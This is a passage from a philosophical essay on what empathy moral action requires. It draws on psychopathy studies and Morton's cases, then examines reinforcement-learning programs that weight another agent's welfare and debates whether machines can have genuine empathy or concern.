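These people's ability to imagine what others feel has limits, though. Chang and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party, and the more callous ones were worse at judging what the characters felt. In another study, adults with psychopathy could work out from a cartoon that one character loved something, but had difficulty when they also had to keep track of what a second character loved. People usually hurt one another in situations more like the dinner party than the simple cartoon, so simple tests may overstate this ability.

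Meffert's result may not reveal a hidden capacity to care, either. The instruction may have made people watch the videos more closely. They may also have followed it by imagining the blows landing on their own hands, which Decety's results suggest would produce a response. Van Dongen (2020) writes in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* that whether empathy leads to concern depends partly on a person's motivation, memories and intentions. A man could try hard to imagine what the person in the video feels because a researcher asked him to, and lose interest once the scan is over.

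Still, the experiment makes it reasonable to suspect that part of the problem is a weak disposition to empathise. In McAuliffe and colleagues' analysis, most people were about as concerned without instructions as when told to imagine someone's feelings. People with psychopathy may differ mainly in needing the instruction. The difference may be one of degree, since ordinary people also tended to avoid empathy when Cameron and colleagues gave them the choice.

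This would matter on the train, where nobody reminds the thief to empathise. If he could imagine the woman's dismay and be moved by it, but never bothers, he is easier to blame than someone who can't, but nearly as dangerous to her.

### Women in prison and at university

Yoder and colleagues gave a version of the task with photographs of hands and feet to 109 women in prison, 27 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. They found no brain region whose response varied with psychopathy score, whether the women imagined the accidents happening to themselves or to someone else. As they had predicted, the differences were instead in how activity in different regions rose and fell together. When the women imagined someone else, for example, those with more callous and manipulative traits had stronger links between regions used in thinking about other minds and regions used in sensing and moving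 the body. Yoder and colleagues suspect that the pictures upset these women less, but say that researchers would need to ask participants about the pain to find out.

The failure to find regional differences in women is a reason not to treat the men's results as a general signature of psychopathy. But it does not show that women with psychopathy respond normally. Whole-brain searches need a strict threshold to avoid false positives, and correlations as weak as those for the men's insula and amygdala would probably not have met it.

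Branchadell, Poy and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, found something closer to the men's pattern in 100 female students in Spain. They used scalp electrodes to measure a brain response that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to a person. More callous students had a weaker response to pictures of injuries when they imagined a stranger in them, but not when they imagined themselves. These students were not prisoners, and the researchers measured callousness with questionnaires. The study also measured attention rather than concern, and people can attend to someone's injury without caring about it.

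Branchadell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers asked participants directly about pictures of people in pain. Those with stronger psychopathic traits reported less concern and thought the pain was less intense. Other studies have found that callous people tolerate more pain themselves. Perhaps they use their own reactions as a guide and underestimate how much the same injury hurts someone else. If so, part of their callousness comes from a mistake in simulating other people's pain, and telling them how much it hurts might help, whereas the cruel man Scheler described already knows.

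### What the relevant empathy might include

These cases suggest five things that the empathy needed for moral action might require. A person might have to represent the other's suffering correctly, have a matching feeling, have a feeling directed at the other's welfare, tend to respond without prompting, and let the response influence what they do for the other's benefit.

In *Empathy and Imagination*, the philosopher Morton distinguishes between feeling what another person feels, reacting suitably to their situation, and making their aims and troubles one's own concern. He thinks a person can do any one of these without the others. In his main example, Melanie is upset because her devious former boyfriend wants her back. She knows she will choose him over the kind man who has just proposed to her, and that it will end badly. Her friend Helen notices that she is upset, asks why, and says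 that hard decisions are exhausting. Melanie snaps at her because the difficulty of the decision isn't what is bothering her.

The table applies the five conditions to Helen and to some other cases.

| Case | Correct representation | Matching feeling | Feeling for the other | Unprompted response | Action for the other's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who leaves the wallet out of concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
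| The practised thief | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Scheler's cruel man | Yes | Not needed | No | Only pleasure | No |
| The priest and Levite, if distress drove them away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Helen | No | Unlikely | Probably | Yes | Yes, but it misfires |
| People with psychopathy told to empathise | Not shown | Perhaps | Not shown | Weaker than usual | Not shown |

Almost every theory of empathy requires a person to represent something correctly, though theories differ over what. Verducci wants the other person to confirm the representation if the empathy is to be moral. Morton thinks people can seldom imagine accurately how another's emotions feel, and that they often don't need to. Helen could have comforted Melanie better if she had known what Melanie was afraid of doing, even if she could not have reproduced Melanie's exact mixture of longing and self-loathing. If correct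 representation were enough, however, the cruel man would have the relevant empathy, so anyone who finds that absurd has to add a further requirement.

Definitions of affective empathy also require a matching feeling, as Smith often seems to. This would exclude a torturer who feels only pleasure, but perhaps not a thief who winces as he takes the wallet. It would include people who cross the road to escape their own distress, and exclude a paramedic who calmly and kindly treats a screaming child. Hoffman's definition doesn't require a match, so it might include her. Neither Scheler nor Batson requires her to feel the child's terror.

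A definition that requires a feeling for the other person, such as Batson's empathic concern, separates the man whose concern keeps him from taking the wallet from the thief and the cruel man. The calm paramedic can still meet it. Scheler's fellow-feeling is directed at what the other person feels, not at their welfare, so it would include the friend who shares Ann's delight at Ben's misfortune. Neither feeling guarantees a good act. The participants who moved Sheri up the waiting list were concerned for her, and Helen may have been concerned for Melanie.

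Philosophers have said less about responding unprompted. Hoffman comes close to requiring it in his account of discipline, because the daughter is supposed to think of her brother's feelings before she acts, when her father isn't there to mention them. Chappell's demand that a good person have some proficiency in imaginative identification may also imply it. This requirement seems to apply more to a person's character than to a single response. A tired nurse may ask whether a patient is frightened only because the question is on her checklist, but if she then feels sorry for him, her concern is real. A nurse who never felt anything for a patient without the checklist would be capable of empathy, but few people would call her empathic.

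Verducci's "moral empathy" has to influence action in some way. Plausibly, a man's concern for the woman on the train must at least count in favour of sparing her. It need not always prevail, since he may care about her and still take her wallet to pay for his child's medicine. This follows from Batson's view that concern produces a motive that other motives can outweigh.

On Prinz's and Maibom's views, a person can judge that theft is wrong without any of these feelings, so somebody with little concern for others could still leave the wallet alone. Whether people with psychopathy often do so is a separate question. Chang and colleagues report that people with psychopathy commit two to three times as many crimes as other people, but that doesn't show which of the five conditions would have stopped them.

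*Rational, emotional, or both?* also leaves open whether deliberately considering others' emotions changes the decisions people with psychopathy make in moral dilemmas, and in which direction. Researchers could give people with psychopathy a chance to make a sacrifice to spare someone real discomfort, and ask only half of them to imagine how that person feels. They would then have to offer everyone the same choice a week later, without the instruction.

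## Machines that compute the other's position

Programmers can make a simple program compute how things stand for someone else, then choose how much the result counts. Setting that weight to zero comes close to removing concern for others while leaving everything else unchanged, which nobody can do to a person.

### Swapping places by arithmetic

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) described an early program of this kind, loosely inspired by empathy and the golden rule. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. In ordinary deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates each action's long-run reward, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate.

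Bussmann and colleagues added a second estimate. After each move, the program constructs a version of the scene in which it and the other agent have exchanged positions. It works out how much reward it could expect from there, judging by its own past rewards, and treats the result as the other agent's prospects. It then learns to choose by a weighted average:

combined value = *w* × own value + (1 − *w*) × value after swapping places

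The researchers call *w* "selfishness". When *w* is 1, the program ignores the other agent, and when it is 0, the program pursues only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short path, on which it will knock into someone, or a detour. The short path is worth 10 to the robot and −8 to the other person, and the detour is worth 6 and 0. If the robot gives its own outcome a weight of *w* and the other person's a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined value of the short path is 10*w* − 8(1 − *w*), or 18*w* − 8, and that of the detour is 6*w*. The detour has the higher value only if *w* is below two thirds. When *w* is 0.5, the detour is worth 3 and the short path 1, so the robot takes the detour. When *w* is 0.8, the detour is worth 4.8 and the short path 6.4, so it takes the short path.

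Both robots calculate the same −8 for the other person, but they behave differently because their designers chose different weights for it. The weight plays the role that concern plays in people. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this division, using "empathy" for estimating the other agent's situation and "ethics" for what the program does about it. Hare would have expected a full grasp of the other's position to supply the weight by itself, but a program with a selfishness of 1 could compute the −8 just as precisely and still take the short path.

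A robot can also choose badly because its estimate is wrong. If the person is on crutches, the collision might really be worth −20. With that figure, the robot with a weight of 0.8 would take the detour, which scores 4.8 against 4 for the short path, so better information would change what it does. A robot with a weight of 0.9 would still take the short path.

In Bussmann and colleagues' first experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it kept working, up to 500 steps. If they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other, which either ended the robot's run or removed the cat. The robot got no penalty for harming the cat, but robots with lower selfishness harmed it less often. They had learned that a cat in the wrong place could end their run, and when they imagined themselves in the cat's place,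 they rated its position as equally bad. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, because harming the cat removed the only danger on the grid.

In the second experiment, a robot and a simulated human could collect nine batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. They split the batteries most evenly when the robot's selfishness was set to 0.5. At 1, the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25, it took fewer than the human.

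### Others who want different things

The swap assumes that the other agent values what the robot values. This is reasonable for collisions, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat will not. A robot that assumed the cat shared this reward would make the same mistake as the host who serves cherry pie to a guest who loathes it. The researchers suggest inferring the other agent's rewards from its behaviour, or letting it signal when something has hurt it.

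*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates how its actions affect another agent without trying to find out what that agent wants. The program generates many sets of random rewards and learns from its own experience how well an agent in each position could do under each set. Before acting, it applies these estimates to the other agent's position, comparing that agent's prospects if the program acts with its prospects if the program does nothing. It then averages the difference over all the sets.

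The test task is based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The program gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vats next to it. If it walks into one, it is stuck until the round ends, which gives it experience of being stuck. The task gives no reward for freeing anyone. Instead, the designers add the averaged difference to the program's reward, along with a penalty for damage that also uses the invented rewards. The table shows how often versions of the program freed a trapped person late in training.

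| Where the person was | Goal only | Goal and damage penalty | Goal and other's prospects | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a vat on the shortest route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| In a vat off the route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Off the route, with an empty vat to avoid | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The first figure shows that good behaviour can be misleading, because the version that pursued only its goal freed nearly everyone whose vat was in its way and almost nobody else. Tong and colleagues report that Empathic Deep Q-Learning also did well when the vat was near the shortest route and poorly when a rescue needed a detour. Without the damage penalty, the program smashed empty vats to save a few steps.

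Averaging over random rewards replaces the assumption that the other agent has the same goal with the assumption that people are better off with more options. That is a safe guess about a drowning child, but not about a girl who has climbed into an empty vat to hide from her friends. She would do better outside the vat under most of the random rewards, so the program would smash her hiding place. Giving people more options is sensible when their preferences are unknown, but it doesn't reveal what those preferences are.

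The designers also still choose the weights. Tong and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20 and found that most made little difference, but at 1 the program broke empty vats to take a shortcut. They say the program aligns itself "autonomously" with human values. It did work out which vats to break, but the researchers had already decided that other agents' prospects would count, and how much.

### Prediction without concern

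In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated prediction from concern more directly. They used active inference, the theory that agents act to bring about what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. Their programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each program predicted its partner's next move from past moves, and a fixed weight determined how much the partner's payoff counted.

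When the weight was 0, pairs of programs never both cooperated, whether or not they learned about their partners as they played. When the programs learned and the weight was 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

This result follows largely from the payoffs. A program that looks only one round ahead and gives no weight to its partner's payoff does better by defecting whatever the partner does, so no prediction could change its choice. If it gives the partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 and its own 0.4, cooperating is always better. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 5, or 2. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3, and defecting is worth 1. The simulation clearly illustrates the difference between understanding and concern, but it is not independent evidence that people work this way.

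The same arithmetic makes the programs easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, a program with a weight of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned nothing. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that later versions should adjust the weight to the partner's behavior.

Cooperation doesn't prove concern either. Against a partner that copied its previous move, a program with a weight of only 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, because it then counted the benefit of its partner cooperating in return. Defection in this game doesn't show whether a program is indifferent to its partner or, like Scheler's cruel man, values its partner's loss. When the researchers used negative weights, which made the partner's loss count as a gain, both programs in a pair defected in every round.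 Pairs of purely self-interested programs both defected in 99.9% of rounds.

In all these programs, the designers specify who or what the other agent is. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, propose that a program could identify the other agent itself by checking which parts of its surroundings it can predict with an adjusted copy of its own decision-making. They tested the idea on a small grid, with a program that started with what another program had learned about collecting food. It observed an agent heading for one edge and a decoy moving at random. It learned to imitate the agent, and after 35 rounds it did nearly as well as the agent.

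So far this is only a way to recognise and model agents, which can also serve harmful aims, as when a pickpocket works out where people are heading. Kuhn and colleagues plan to combine the other agent's aims with the program's own, and say that such a system would tend to care for others. But somebody would still have to decide how to combine them, including how much weight to give the other agent's aims.

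### The argument from medical care

Even a program with a generous weight may seem to lack the empathy that people want from one another. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that no machine can have the empathy patients need, which is to imagine, guided by one's own emotional responses, how a particular moment feels to a particular patient. They give three reasons why this empathy matters. Patients tell doctors more when they sense that the doctor is responding to them emotionally. Patients ignore about half of medical recommendations but are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried by worrying news. Cancer patients cope better with a diagnosis if they feel the doctor who delivered it empathised with them.

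All three reasons concern what patients perceive. A doctor who convincingly acted worried would presumably hear as much of the patient's history as one who was worried. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study in which health professionals thought ChatGPT had a better bedside manner than doctors who answered the same questions online, though the professionals were judging answers written for other people. The evidence about patients therefore supports seeming empathic, and Montemayor and colleagues need another reason to insist on real empathy. They object on moral grounds that simulated empathy manipulates patients by triggering responses meant for someone who feels with them.

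The psychologist Anat Perry has made a related argument, that people value a machine's empathy only until they learn where it came from. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that attitudes can change, and that a parent's empathy for a child is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. This is a good reply, but by the same reasoning, believing in a machine's empathy doesn't make it real. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that machines may be unable to share feelings, and object only to letting people's attitudes decide the matter.

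Montemayor and colleagues also say that empathy is not an inference from one's own case. If so, Empathic Deep Q-Learning is not empathy, since it infers the cat's prospects from the robot's own rewards. But Smith's spectator, who imagines himself on the rack, also starts from his own case. Montemayor and colleagues assert, but do not show, that machines can understand others only by starting from their own case.

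Montemayor and colleagues consider the objection that a machine could have "empathy*", which has the same results as empathy without the feeling. They answer that a machine has no intention to help, so it could help a patient only by accident. The vat experiment suggests a way to test part of this answer. The version of the program that pursued only its goal freed people by accident, because their vats were in its way. The version that took account of the other's prospects also freed people whose vats were off its route, which is hard to call an accident. Montemayor and colleagues could say that the intention belonged to the designers. That seems right about this program, but it doesn't show that no machine could intend to help.

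### The comparison with psychopathy

In The Conversation, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that machines can't have genuine empathy, by which she means something close to affective empathy, because they feel nothing. They can recognise emotions, imitate empathy and manipulate people, which she compares to the popular idea of a psychopath. She also notes that, unlike a psychopath, a machine doesn't choose its own purposes, because its designers choose them.

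The comparison with psychopathy is a fair warning about a chatbot that a company built to sound caring and sell subscriptions, but it fits the other programs less well. A robot with low selfishness spares the cat, while the practised thief does not spare the woman on the train. People with psychopathy also seem able to respond to pain, at least their own, unlike machines as Misselhorn describes them. If machines feel nothing, a designer could change the weight but could not awaken any feeling in them.

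### A state that does everything concern does

Functionalists would question whether machines must lack concern. They hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states, regardless of whether it is in a brain or a computer.

A woman who is concerned about a friend in hospital notices news about his illness that she would otherwise have skipped. She is relieved when his fever falls and ashamed when she forgets to ring. She would give up a holiday to visit him, though perhaps not her job, and she stops bringing soup when she learns that he hates it. If a machine had a state that did all of this, a functionalist would say the machine was concerned about him, and anyone who disagreed would have to say what was missing.

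One answer is that the machine would only be simulating concern. Montemayor and colleagues cite Sherry Turkle's view that simulated intelligence may be intelligence, but simulated emotion cannot be emotion. A functionalist can ask why the two should differ. A simulated sum is a real sum even though a simulated storm is not a real storm, so Turkle's view needs an argument that concern is more like the storm.

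A stronger answer is that the machine might do everything the woman does without feeling anything. The functionalist could reply that relief and shame are already on the list, and that once the machine has them there is nothing more to feel. Many philosophers find this incredible, and no experiment on behaviour could settle it. Montemayor and colleagues can't easily object, though, because they say that empathising doesn't require any particular felt quality of experience. They rely instead on attention and intention, which a functionalist would also explain by their function.

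Even a functionalist should say that the existing programs have at most a fragment of concern, because a weight does only one of the things that concern does, which is to make someone else's payoff count in a choice. Nothing in Empathic Deep Q-Learning corresponds to relief or shame, and the prisoner's dilemma program gives a partner the same weight even after that partner has exploited it a hundred times.

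*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* says that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so requiring a machine to feel something sets a higher standard than usual. Machines could plausibly meet the usual standard. But so could the man who steals the woman's wallet and then comforts her about it, since he understands her dismay and tells her so.

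### Something to lose

Some researchers think a machine must have something of its own at stake before it can care about anyone. Albarracin and colleagues cite Christov-Moore and others and Pae, who argue that stable care depends on having internal conditions to maintain, as an animal maintains its temperature. *Why care resists coding* likewise describes care as grounded in "mutual vulnerability", which current medical AI lacks.

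A machine that could really be damaged might represent damage to others better. This idea is appealing because the programs have so little to project onto others. When the cat runs into the robot, the robot stops earning points and another round begins.

But having something to lose is not enough to make a machine care about others. A torturer has a body and may dread pain, yet still hurts people. The robot survived more easily if it harmed the cat, so giving it more to lose would also give it more reason to do harm. Albarracin and colleagues, citing Bach, suggest that a machine may need something like social urges, which it could satisfy only if others were doing well. This would remove some of the conflict between its interests and theirs, but it raises Batson's question of whether the machine would be helping others or relieving itself. One test would be to let it satisfy the urge by switching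 off its camera, and see whether it still helped.

### Acting well without empathy

The programs meet some of the conditions for relevant empathy better than others. The cat robot represents the other's position correctly when the same things are bad for both, and the prisoner's dilemma program predicted a constant defector almost perfectly. All the programs that give others some weight respond without a reminder, which people with psychopathy often fail to do, though the designers' instruction could also be seen as a permanent reminder. Their actions benefit others, at least when the weight is high enough. But nothing in their design suggests that they have a feeling that matches the other's, and a number takes the place of the feeling a person would have for the other. They are therefore not empathic on any view that requires feeling.

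These machines could still act well. Bussmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary program that lost 100 points whenever it harmed the cat. It too learned to avoid harming the cat, although it never swapped places with anything. Similarly, a man can leave a wallet alone because it isn't his, without imagining the owner's loss. Misselhorn herself says empathy may not be strictly necessary for morality.

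Rules also have a weakness, because designers have to think of the cases in advance. The vat program that was penalized only for damage broke almost nothing but left people trapped. Bussmann and colleagues wanted a program to estimate others' prospects because nobody can list every way a robot might hurt someone. That is a good reason to build such programs even if they have no empathy.

Some good acts seem to need someone who feels. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant, which can help a patient without making the patient feel truly cared for, from uses such as therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is thought to be critical. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds that a machine's expressions of shared sorrow are untruthful, however well worded. If that is right, a machine cannot commiserate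 with a widow and would be wrong to pretend to, but it could still notice that she has not left the house since the funeral and let her sister know.
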